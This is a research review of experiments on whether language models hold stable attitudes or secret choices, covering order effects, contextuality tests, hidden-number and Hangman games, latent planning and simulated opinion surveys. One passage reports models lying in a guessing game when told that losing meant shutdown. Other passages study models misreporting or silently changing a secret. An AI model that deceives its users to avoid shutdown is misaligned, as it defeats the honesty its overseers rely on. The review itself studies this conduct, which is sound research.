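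Stronger evidence would have to separate the two assumptions. Tull and Ozawa suggest using a Bell inequality, a test from physics. An experimenter could show people two images and ask one question about each at the same time, choosing each question from two options. Suppose the choice of question about one image never affected the answers about the other, but the pairs of answers were still more strongly correlated than the inequality allows. Then no model in which ordinary hidden states separately determine the answers about each image could explain the results. Tull and Ozawa think the main obstacle is finding judgments that don't affect each other.

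### Dependence beyond the shifts

Researchers can use *contextuality-by-default*, an approach that Ehtibar Dzhafarov, Janne Kujala and colleagues developed, to ask a more modest question about the data. Order effects show that the marginals shift, and this approach tests whether the two answers also depend on each other in a way that those shifts can't account for.

The approach treats "A when asked first" and "A when asked second" as two separate quantities, because no respondent gives both. It then looks for a way to match them up, as if every respondent had an answer to both A and B for each question order. The minimum share of respondents whose answer to A changes between orders equals the shift in A's marginal. If the share answering yes to A rises from 50 to 60 percent, at least 10 percent of respondents must change their answer. The same applies to B.

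Whether a person's two answers differ can change between orders only if at least one of the answers changes. If both answers change as rarely as the marginals allow, *q* can't be larger than the two shifts added together:

|*q*| ≤ |shift in A| + |shift in B|

Kujala and Dzhafarov proved that for two yes-or-no questions, such a matching exists whenever a condition equivalent to this one holds. Kang rewrote their condition in terms of *q*. Results that violate this condition are *contextual*, meaning that the answers depend on each other more than the shifts in the marginals can account for.

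In the Clinton–Gore poll, the shifts add up to about 15 points and *q* is 0.3 points in size, far below the limit. The Hall of Fame poll fails the QQ equality with a *q* of 15 points, but its shifts add up to about 24, so it isn't contextual either. Any poll with *q* = 0 meets the condition, so passing the QQ equality, which some researchers treat as a sign of quantum-like thinking, guarantees that the results are not contextual in this sense.

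A contextual result would be more surprising, but it wouldn't show that people lack stored attitudes. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on A and on B, and half of people say yes to each. When A comes first, everyone's second answer matches their first, and when B comes first, everyone's second answer is the opposite of their first. All the marginals stay at 50 percent, but the share of people whose two answers differ is 0 percent when A comes first and 100 percent when B does, which breaks the condition by as much as possible.

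The QQ equality can fail for equally ordinary reasons, such as a slight preference for agreeing. If the respondents in the first example repeated "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, their two answers would differ in 24 percent of cases when A came first and 32 percent when B did, giving a *q* of −0.08.

| Result | What it counts against | How attitudes could still be stored | How answers could still be constructed |
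|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect, *q* = 0 | Any influence that changes the joint answer distribution between orders | People report fixed opinions undisturbed | People guess each answer separately, or use a procedure that question order doesn't affect |
| Order effect, *q* = 0 | Fixed answers that questioning leaves undisturbed | People with fixed opinions repeat or contradict their first answer | People answer by projection, or start blank and form each answer in turn |
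| *q* not zero, but within the summed shifts | The projective model and symmetric repetition | People with fixed opinions repeat "yes" more readily than "no" | People answer as in a more general quantum model, or background information changes what comes to mind |
| *q* larger than the summed shifts | Also any account in which each answer changes only as much as its marginal requires | People with fixed opinions follow different habits in the two orders | People combine the questions differently in each order |

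## The equality tested on a language model

Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that answered the questions about job applicants K and L. Kang's literature search, completed in July 2026, found no earlier test of this kind on a language model, and nobody appears to have published a replication on a larger model since. Other models also show order effects. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, randomizing question order changed the results for four open models but made no clear difference among people. The experiment did not test the equality.

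### Following every branch of the interview

A pollster needs two groups of respondents, because a person who has answered two questions in one order can't answer them afresh in the other. A language model can start again from the same text as often as a researcher likes, so Kang could measure every path through the interview. For a pair of questions X and Y, the procedure was:

1. Ask X and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
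2. Write "yes" into the conversation as the model's answer to X, ask Y, and read the probabilities again.
3. Go back, write "no" as the answer to X instead, and ask Y again.
4. Multiply along each path. If "yes" to X has a probability of 0.8, and "yes" to Y has a probability of 0.3 after that "yes", then "yes" to both has a probability of 0.24.
5. Do all of this again with Y first.

For 13 of the 18 question pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and every question came with a key, such as "A = A few" and "B = Many". To counterbalance the labels, Kang swapped the letters, repeated the whole procedure, translated both sets of results back into the original options and averaged them. The other five pairs used the words "Yes" and "No" and had no swapped version.

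The test is meant to measure whether the first answer influences the second. Asking X and Y in separate conversations and multiplying the two "yes" probabilities would be simpler, but it would assume that there is no influence. The product would also be the same in both orders, so every model would pass with *q* = 0.

Using each question's probability in its actual position doesn't solve the problem. In the pair Kang labels s1-07, "yes" had a probability of 38.7 percent for both questions when X came first. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 47 percent chance that the two answers differ, but they practically never did.

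### Thirteen failures and five passes

Ten of the pairs came from old opinion surveys, including the Clinton–Gore poll. Three more were copies of survey questions with the names changed, such as from Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized the polls. Kang found no clear sign that it had, though three pairs are too few to rule out memorization. The last five were new, including the one about K and L.

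Kang read the probabilities directly, so there was no sampling error to allow for, and a pair passed if *q* was within 0.02 of zero. This standard is stricter than the one for the human data, where Wang and Busemeyer's small experiment on affirmative action passed with a *q* of 0.043. The strict standard does not explain the model's results, because in 11 of the 13 pairs that failed, *q* was at least 0.18 from zero.

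These are six of the 18 pairs. The second column is the sum of the absolute changes in the two "yes" probabilities when the order is reversed.

| Questions | Summed shifts | *q* | *q* with original letters | *q* with swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 0.74 | 0.18 | −0.56 | 0.92 |
| Blair and Brown | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Racial hostility | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
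| Pair s1-07 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Affirmative action | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Applicants K and L | 0.56 | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |

Three of the five passes, including affirmative action, mean little because reversing the question order barely changed the answers. Only racial hostility and s1-07 passed with large order effects. Even for racial hostility, the order effect depended on which letter was assigned to which answer. The shifts added up to 0.82 with one assignment and 0.01 with the other.

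No pair was certifiably contextual, meaning that *q* never clearly exceeded the summed shifts. Sixteen pairs were within the limit. For the other two, one of which was the pair K and L, *q* and the summed shifts were so close that the tiny probability the model gave to words other than the two permitted answers could have decided the result.

### A pass that the projective model can't explain

Pair s1-07 shows how little a pass can reveal. These are its joint answer distributions, averaged over the two letter assignments:

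| Pair of answers | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 38.7% | 0% |
| Yes to X, no to Y | 0% | 0% |
| No to X, yes to Y | 0% | 0% |
| No to both | 61.3% | 100% |

The "yes" probability for each question changes by 39 points, but the two answers never differ in either order, so *q* = 0.

A model that always copied its first answer would produce exactly this table, and so would a model with a fixed commitment to fairness. Kang classifies the pair as one about reciprocity, since one question asks whether one side should do something and the other asks whether its counterpart should do the same. A model committed to fairness might have no settled answer to X, but once it had answered one question, it would give the same answer to the other.

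The projective model, which predicts the equality, can't produce the results in the table. When Y comes first, the answers to Y and then X are both "no" with near certainty. In the projective model, this can happen only if the belief vector already lies in both "no" subspaces. The answer to X would then also be "no" when X comes first, but "yes" had a probability of 38.7 percent. A researcher who looked only at *q* would have taken this pair as support for the model.

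### Swapping the letters

For Clinton and Gore, the average *q* of 0.18 is far from both of the measurements behind it. With the original letters, the two answers differed 56 percentage points less often in one question order than in the other, but with the letters swapped, they differed 92 points more often in that same order. The average for Blair and Brown is also 0.18, but it comes from one clear failure and one pass.

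The choice of letter has nothing to do with whether Clinton is honest, so both a stored attitude toward Clinton and an answer constructed from considerations about Clinton should stay the same after the swap. The swap reveals a fault in the measurement, closer to the misread chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues classed as artifacts than to a constructed preference.

The fault is common. Swapping the letters turned a failure into a pass for four of the 13 pairs with letters, and changed either *q* or the summed shifts by more than 0.3 for eight. Averaging removes a letter bias only if the bias adds as much under one assignment as it subtracts under the other, which is unlikely when answers jump between near-certain "yes" and near-certain "no". The averages are therefore most reliable where the two assignments agree, as they do for affirmative action. Kang could not make this comparison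 for the five pairs answered with "Yes" and "No", all of which failed.

### When every answer is nearly certain

In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99 percent for one answer or the other, which Kang calls saturation.

When a model is saturated, meaning completely certain of every answer it gives, the equality checks only whether reversing the question order changes an even number of its two answers. Changing exactly one answer turns a matching pair into a differing pair or the reverse, so *q* is 1 or −1. If both answers change or neither does, *q* is 0. The result is therefore not evidence for or against projection, repetition or any other mechanism.

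Such a model also can't be contextual under a single letter assignment, because a *q* of 1 requires at least one answer to change completely, which makes the summed shifts at least 1. Several of Kang's failures come close to this extreme. For K and L, *q* and the summed shifts are both 0.56, because question order changed the answer about L but not the answer about K. Finding no contextuality in these results is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers lack it.

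Kang tried to get more varied answers by telling the model to respond as "an average adult American survey respondent" in the year of the original poll. This was possible for eight pairs, and seven of them were still saturated. The share of individual probabilities above 99 percent for these pairs went from 78 to 79 percent. The answers changed a great deal, however. For racial hostility, *q* went from 0.00 to 0.65, and for a pair from a 1979 survey it went from −0.01 to −1.00, as far from zero as it can be. Six of the eight pairs failed the equality test.

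The experiment can't show why the answers were so extreme. Instruction tuning may have taught the model to commit to an answer, or the letters themselves may have influenced its choices. The model may also have strong preferences on some of these questions. A researcher would have to compare versions of the same model before and after instruction tuning, and vary the form of the answers, to separate these explanations.

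### One respondent instead of a thousand

In the Gallup poll, people disagreed about Clinton, and 54 percent said that he was honest. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 54 percent, the number describes one program's uncertainty about the next word of one text, not disagreement between people.

A correlation between the two answers also means something different for a model than for a group of poll respondents. Gallup's respondents who trusted Clinton were far more likely to trust Gore than those who did not. Much of that gap probably existed before the poll, since people who like one politician tend to like his running mate. In Kang's procedure, the "yes" and "no" branches use the same weights and the same text except for the answer written in, so any gap between them is an effect of that answer. A single model whose second answer did not depend on the first would therefore show no correlation,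 whereas a population can give strongly correlated answers even if the first question changes nobody's opinion.

Asking a model to answer as an *average* respondent does not reproduce the spread of answers in the population. A model with exact information about how Americans felt in 1997 could reasonably give the majority's answer every time, since a typical person would most likely have given that answer.

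Drawing many answers from the same prompt does not either. As a check, Kang drew 200 pairs of answers in each question order for two of the question pairs, and the frequencies agreed with the probabilities already measured.

Researchers could imitate a poll better by giving the model many specific personas, such as a retired teacher in Ohio and a young engineer in Texas, asking each one the questions in both orders, and averaging the results. Opposite values of *q* could cancel out in the average, as they can in a mixed population, so Kang recommends reporting the separate results as well.

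This design works only if the personas answer differently. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had GPT-5 answer as 553 personas, each given the age, sex, education and home state of a participant in an earlier study. Each persona made 78 estimates, from 0 to 100, of how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states in 2020. The researchers counted how often GPT-5 broke the rules of probability and found no robust effect of age, sex or education on this rate. The rate depended much more on which states the questions were about. Personas might have a larger effect on questions of value than on election forecasts, but a researcher would need to check this before treating a group of personas as a population.

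The test could also use a base model, which has not gone through instruction tuning. Kang cites evidence that base models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are often well calibrated, and that later training can make them less so. A base model might therefore give less extreme answers. It would still be a single respondent, and its answers would not show what attitudes the finished assistant has.

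With graded answers, a model doesn't have to turn a mild preference into a near-certain "yes". A model that leans slightly toward interviewing L could answer 60 out of 100, and a researcher could see whether the question about K moved that number to 55 or to 20. The QQ equality applies to yes-or-no answers, but researchers could instead use the version for probability estimates that Costello and Watts describe. For existing yes-or-no data, the log-odds that Armstrong uses partly help because they still show a change from 99 to 99.9 percent.

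### Coherent estimates from GPT-5

Imannezhad and colleagues did not test the equality or contextuality, but their results show how a larger model gives graded answers. People in the original study made the same kind of mistake as in the Linda experiment in 58.5 percent of their judgments about combined results, for example by rating Trump more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio. GPT-5 did so in 18.8 percent. In more than a third of their mistakes, people rated both results together as more likely than either one alone, compared with 0.5 percent of GPT-5's mistakes.

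An early quantum model of judgment allows the milder mistake but not the extreme one. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore conclude that GPT-5 resembles that model more than it does people, but they acknowledge that GPT-5 may have made too few mistakes for the pattern to mean much.

GPT-5's estimates for Biden and Trump in the same state added up to almost exactly 100, while people's totals were off by about 25 points on average. Stored probabilities could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 read its earlier estimate and subtracted it from 100. Each persona answered the six questions about single states first, and the seven most recent questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so GPT-5 could see its estimate of Trump's chance of winning Ohio when it later estimated Biden's.

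### Contextuality in other tests

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports the contextuality that Kang did not find. The researchers had five open models fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about two people, such as a mechanic who calls a customer to report that a repair is finished. When a preceding sentence used "her" for the customer, the models became more likely to call the *mechanic* "she", although the customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's. In most of the models, the other person's pronoun predicted the answer better than gender stereotypes about the role did.

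This is good evidence that the models had no fixed answer about the mechanic. Kumar and colleagues report that 19 to 52 percent of sentence pairs, depending on the model, were contextual. They go further and conclude that the bias in those pairs is "constructed anew" in each setting.

These percentages should be treated with caution. The researchers wrote in the first pronoun instead of letting the models choose it, and the formula in the paper's appendix calculates the link between the two pronouns by multiplying their separate probabilities. As printed, this formula could never detect contextuality. If answers are coded as 1 and −1, the product of two averages can't change by more than the sum of the changes in the averages, and contextuality requires a larger change. The reported figures must therefore come from another calculation or a mistake. They also depend on the order of the answer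 options, much as Kang's results depend on the letters. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun was listed first, compared with 3 percent when the feminine pronoun was first.

The largest search for contextuality used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, generated nearly 52 million examples of a small puzzle. One of them begins with an apple and a strawberry, and continues with three separate statements:

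- One of them is red, and the same one is round.
- One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

No single assignment of red, round and sweet to the two fruits fits all three statements. BERT's only task was to predict, for each statement separately, whether its first half was about the apple or the strawberry. Of the examples, 71.1 percent were contextual by the criterion Kang uses, extended to three statements, and 0.148 percent were contextual by a stricter criterion.

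The contradiction that makes these examples contextual comes from the researchers' sentences, so we can learn little from the results about how BERT forms a judgment. Saturation also affects the results. Lo and colleagues suggest that BERT often chose the same word for all three statements with near certainty. If it always chose "apple", the red fruit would be the apple in the first statement and the strawberry in the third. That is one complete change of answer, which is exactly the criterion's limit for counting an example as contextual. Many of the examples are at this limit, so small differences in probability decide whether they count as contextual.

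A third group of tests uses the Bell inequality from physics. In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including large commercial ones, to interpret sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", while playing characters such as a surgeon or a bus driver. They combined the correlations between interpretations into a number, S, that should stay between −2 and 2 if the meanings were fixed independently of the context. S fell outside that range in 36 percent of the configurations they tested, and they conclude that models produce meanings instead of retrieving them.

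But the values clustered around 2, and each configuration had only ten trials, so chance alone would put many estimates above 2. The calculation also does not account for the direct influence of context on each answer. An earlier paper on the same test, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), warned that this influence could explain values above 2.

Sienicki (2026) makes a similar objection to *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), which reported an S of 4 for language models as a sign of strong entanglement, the link between quantum particles that the Bell inequality was designed to detect. Quantum theory allows an S of at most about 2.83, so 4 can't be evidence of ordinary entanglement. Sienicki adds that a Bell test needs separate respondents who don't know each other's questions, whereas a prompt can contain both questions. Researchers could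 easily meet that condition by running two copies of a model in isolation. Each copy's answer would then depend only on its own prompt and random draws, so S could exceed 2 only by chance, whether the model stored its attitudes or constructed them.

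## Whether a model keeps an unspoken commitment

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. An honest player chooses the object at the start and bases every answer on it without naming it, which is persistence in the strictest sense. A model normally couldn't get this choice from its weights or the visible conversation, since the choice differs from game to game and nobody writes it down.

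Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that when a user tells a language model to think of an object for a guessing game, it makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones without committing to an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

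*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested the possibility that a model makes a hidden choice but sometimes misreports it. Two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. In another condition, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9 percent, so they could report a secret reliably when the text contained one.

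The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so no run could have contained its own random choice. A model could still settle on one option because of the wording and keep that choice internally without writing it down, but the spread of answers suggests that these two models did not.

### Why the "yes" probabilities must add up to 1

Huang and colleagues told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then inserted a fixed reply from the model saying that it had. Instead of asking for the number, they asked whether it was 1, and in separate conversations whether it was 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

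Let P(*i*) be the probability that the model chooses the number *i*. If it chooses before hearing the question and answers honestly, it says "yes" to *i* exactly when it has chosen *i*. Therefore:

P("yes" to 1) + … + P("yes" to 10) = P(1) + … + P(10) = 1

The sum is 1 even if the model strongly prefers some numbers. For example, a model that picks 7 in 60 percent of conversations and 3 in the other 40 percent will say "yes" to 7 with probability 0.6, to 3 with probability 0.4, and to any other number with probability 0.

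Eleven of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, had sums below 0.05. They said "no" to practically every number, including whichever one they had supposedly chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were judging how likely a guess was to be right, and any one guess out of ten is probably wrong. The other results followed no clear pattern by size or release date:

| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
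|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |

The sums for the August version of GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model are close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. But GPT-4o's sum depended on the range of numbers. It was 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A model that really chose a number would have a sum of 1 for every range.

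A fixed bias can also produce a sum near 1. Most models that ever said "yes" did so mainly for seven, which is also the number people pick most often. A model that always said "yes" to seven and "no" to every other number would score exactly 1 without choosing anything during the conversation. GPT-4o came close to this when Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature, which makes a model produce unlikely tokens less often. It said "yes" to seven 89.5 percent of the time and to six 8.5 percent of the time, and its sum was 0.985.

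A low sum doesn't prove that a model has made no choice either, because the test works only if the model answers honestly. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models write down a chosen object at every turn of a guessing game, then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. With no incentive to lie, none of the three models denied every candidate. When the instructions said that losing would mean being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42 percent of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent, and GPT-4o in none. Huang and colleagues' prompt contained no such threat, so lying probably doesn't explain their many sums of zero.

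### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also had two models play a version of twenty questions with up to 250 questions. Each question compared the secret object with another object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended early if no object could fit all the model's answers. In some games, GPT-4o received the correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on, a reminder of its secret object at every turn, or both.

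| Model and help given | Average questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o with rankings | 55 | 3% |
| GPT-4o with its object | 68 | 21% |
| GPT-4o with both | 88 | 27.5% |

The last row shows that GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games when it had both the object and the rankings in its context, so many of the contradictions must have come from poor comparisons. This makes it hard to accept Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is keeping the hidden object in mind. The game is therefore weaker evidence of a missing commitment than the number test.

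In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (November 2026) reported five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. ChatGPT had to choose a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it had to say how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 such numbers, so a computer could check after every answer which ones were still possible.

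ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, and the first contradictions came at turns 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. At the end, it named a number in four games and said in the fifth that it had forgotten the number. Scoring mistakes could explain some of the contradictions, but the four numbers it named were inconsistent with 22 of the 26 answers it had given in those games. The sample is small, and all the games were played in Turkish from one account on a single day.

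Perfect consistency would not have shown that ChatGPT had chosen a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that has no secret number. For each guess, it randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier answers and scores the guess against that number. This host never contradicts itself and, as with the urn whose contents change with every draw, behaves as if it had a fixed hidden value. Its games have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host who chose at random before the first guess. In simulations, a sensible guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

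Researchers can also ask for the secret partway through the game, using a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect later turns. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this after every turn. In a game with ten numbers, GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43 percent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed on every turn. In a similar game with ten objects or other entities, the rates were 23 percent for GPT-4o and 12 percent for Claude.

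Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the model may have had no belief to drift, since each report could be a new answer to a slightly longer text. In Shkolnikov's experiment, repeated questions produced similar changes when the models had only been told to choose, but almost none when the text contained the choice.

### Private notes that disappear

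Reasoning models write notes to themselves before replying, and they could record a secret there. This can help only if the software keeps the notes for the next turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model changing its secret when the notes were not kept. Gemini 3 was hosting Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. In the summary of its first-turn reasoning, the word was "GALAXY". When asked in the next turn whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, and in its reasoning the word was now "JUNGLE".

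Baldelli and colleagues then tested four open reasoning models. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation, asked for the secret word in one copy, and asked about that word and four other possible words in the other copies. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The models passed in 2 to 12 percent of games when the software deleted their notes after each turn, and in 82 to 98 percent when it kept them. For three of the four models, a short private memory worked about as well and used roughly a tenth as much text.

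Baldelli and colleagues also argue that no model limited to the public conversation can host such a game properly. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses Z. The right answer is "no" for "planet" and "yes" for "puzzle", but the model has the same text in both cases, so its probability of saying "yes" is the same and it can't be right for both words. But this argument assumes that the secret varies between games. A model whose weights led it to "planet" every time could host perfectly without any notes. The four models did favor a few words, and the larger of the two OpenAI models chose "planet" particularly often.

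According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, practice now varies. OpenAI's guidance describes discarding the notes after each turn, but developers can choose to keep them, and newer Claude models keep them by default. The same model could therefore pass or fail a hidden-choice test depending on whether the software keeps its notes. Passing with the notes kept would not show an unwritten commitment, because the model would be reading its choice from text hidden from the user.

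A reasoning model can also get the right answer without having chosen anything earlier. Huang and colleagues told models to think of four numbers, then walked them through a magic trick in which they rearranged and removed numbers until one was left. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number always matches one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 got a match in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, while the best model without reasoning got 39. But the models' earlier replies were scripted, so a reasoning model could have invented four numbers and worked through the whole trick at the end.

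### Plans within a single reply

Despite these failures, a model can still have unwritten states that affect what it writes later. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" was one such state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for others in Qwen3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, internal patterns representing "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching such patterns off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases where models had failed to write it.

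Evidence for longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, based on interventions on their internal states during rhyming and question-answering tasks.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that the upcoming rhyme could be read from the internal state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models were still relying on the last word of the first line. A researcher can therefore read a future word from a model's internal state even when the model isn't using it as a plan.

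A model's answer can also settle before it appears. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested, simple arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before its verdict. Its preference for "yes" or "no" became stable on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, sometimes even when the verdict was wrong. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a case where the decision seems to form late. When two documents in the prompt conflicted, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from a Qwen model's internal state which one it would follow, but only as it was producing the answer. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt.

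These plans are compatible with the failures in the number games. The first line of the couplet leads the model to "rabbit", but the text of a number game doesn't lead it to any particular number, except through biases such as the preference for seven.

### From secret numbers to values

If Huang and colleagues had told a model to think of the capital of France, it would presumably have answered "yes" to Paris and "no" to every other city, giving a sum of 1. It would not have needed to store anything between turns, because the same weights would lead to Paris each time. A firm disposition to value honesty could last through a conversation in the same way. A model that fails the number game has kept no private choice, but its weights may still contain values.

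Training can make these repeated answers steadier. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their values at the start of the game. Its reported choice then changed on 14 percent of turns, down from 37 percent. The training added no place to store a secret, so the model must have improved by reaching similar answers more often as the text grew.

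The games are more informative about questions that a model's weights leave undecided, such as whether to interview candidate L. Unlike a person, an evenly split model can't silently settle the matter at random, but once it has written down a choice, it can hold to it firmly. When Shkolnikov let the models pick an option at random and left the result in the conversation, they later favored that option in about 99 percent of cases. They also gave reasons for the choice, although it had been random. Ariely and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, whose later prices were influenced by an arbitrary first price.

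Shanahan and colleagues extend the argument from secret objects to characters. When a model plays an unspecified person, that person's age, politics and opinions are not fixed in advance. Many characters fit the conversation at first, and each answer rules some of them out. The character may seem to have had a coherent set of views all along, but a second conversation from the same starting prompt could produce a character with different views.

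## What simulated surveys show about stability

Researchers put survey questions to language models for two purposes. Some want the model's own view, so they ask it, for example, whether the government should build more affordable housing. Others want to know what people think, so they tell the model to answer as a 58-year-old Republican who owns her home, repeat this with thousands of other descriptions, and treat the answers as a cheap opinion poll. Answers change with the details of the questionnaire in both kinds of study, but only the first kind is about attitudes that could be the model's own.

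### A picture of other people

To answer a survey question as a Republican homeowner, a model has to estimate what such a person would say. An accurate answer shows that the model has learned something about Republican homeowners. It could have learned this whatever its own view of housing, so its answer isn't evidence of that view.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 16 models estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. They expressed each model's average error as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, which would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 10 percentage points.

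Simulating a panel of 16 individual personas was not consistently more accurate than asking directly for the percentages. The estimates improved when the prompt included real results for other questions in the same survey. Both findings make sense if a simulated respondent is an estimate about other people, since data about a population should improve an estimate of its views. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When the most accurate model missed by more than five points, the second most accurate erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between models doesn't show that their estimates of public opinion are right.

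Other errors depend on the model. Kim and Cho (*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, 2026) gave about 8,000 fictional Korean personas to each of two models and compared their answers with a national survey on digital services. The average error was 14 to 19 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's errors followed a stereotype about age, while the errors of EXAONE, a Korean model, looked more like a general tendency to say yes.

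A model can also answer individual questions roughly as people do but miss how their opinions are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey about politics, religion, family and other subjects. They prompted a small model, phi-3, to answer as members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and compared it with a model trained on text that members of each group had written. The trained model came closer to the groups' answers on single questions. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing which answers rise and fall together across groups, but neither matched the human pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency with related attitudes as one sign of a genuine preference. But a poor match in this study shows that the model simulates Germans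 or conservatives inaccurately, and its own values could still be consistent.

Simulations give some indirect evidence about a model's own leanings. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports on ten models that answered 63 questions about values in 11 languages, with and without instructions to take a particular culture's perspective. The instructions moved the answers toward the values of the relevant country, but a systematic bias remained. A bias that persists under many personas may come from a stable default, or from training data that covers some countries much less than others.

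### The early studies

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, backstories based on real participants in a long-running survey of American voters. According to Kim and Cho, the simulated opinions matched the survey reasonably well, including the relationships between attitudes. The backstories addressed the problem that one model without a persona can't represent a varied population, but they could not show whether the answers would stay the same if the form of the questions changed.

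In the same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues asked whose opinions models express. They measured the probability that models assigned to each answer letter on multiple-choice opinion questions, then compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Using probabilities removed the randomness of drawing single answers, but any preference the models had for particular letters could still affect the results.

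Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this method to 43 models and found that such preferences were strong. Their 25 questions came from a large US Census Bureau survey and covered topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the person had given birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex and very unevenly on the one about giving birth. But each model's answers were about as spread out on one question as on another, and all the models had a substantial bias in how often they chose the letter A.

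The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options, which cancels any preference for a particular answer letter. The averages were close to an even split among the options, whatever the model's size or training data. A model like this will seem to agree most with whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, and this explained much of the apparent similarity between models and particular groups. Instruction tuning did not remove the pattern, though it brought the answers closer to the census in models with more than 70 billion weights.

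These results are a strong reason for caution about the method, but weaker evidence about whether models have values. The census questions ask for facts about a person the prompt doesn't describe, so they don't measure attitudes. An average near an even split can also hide which of two patterns produced it, as Kang's averages over swapped letters did. The model may give the options similar probabilities in every ordering, or it may choose A with near certainty whatever A stands for.

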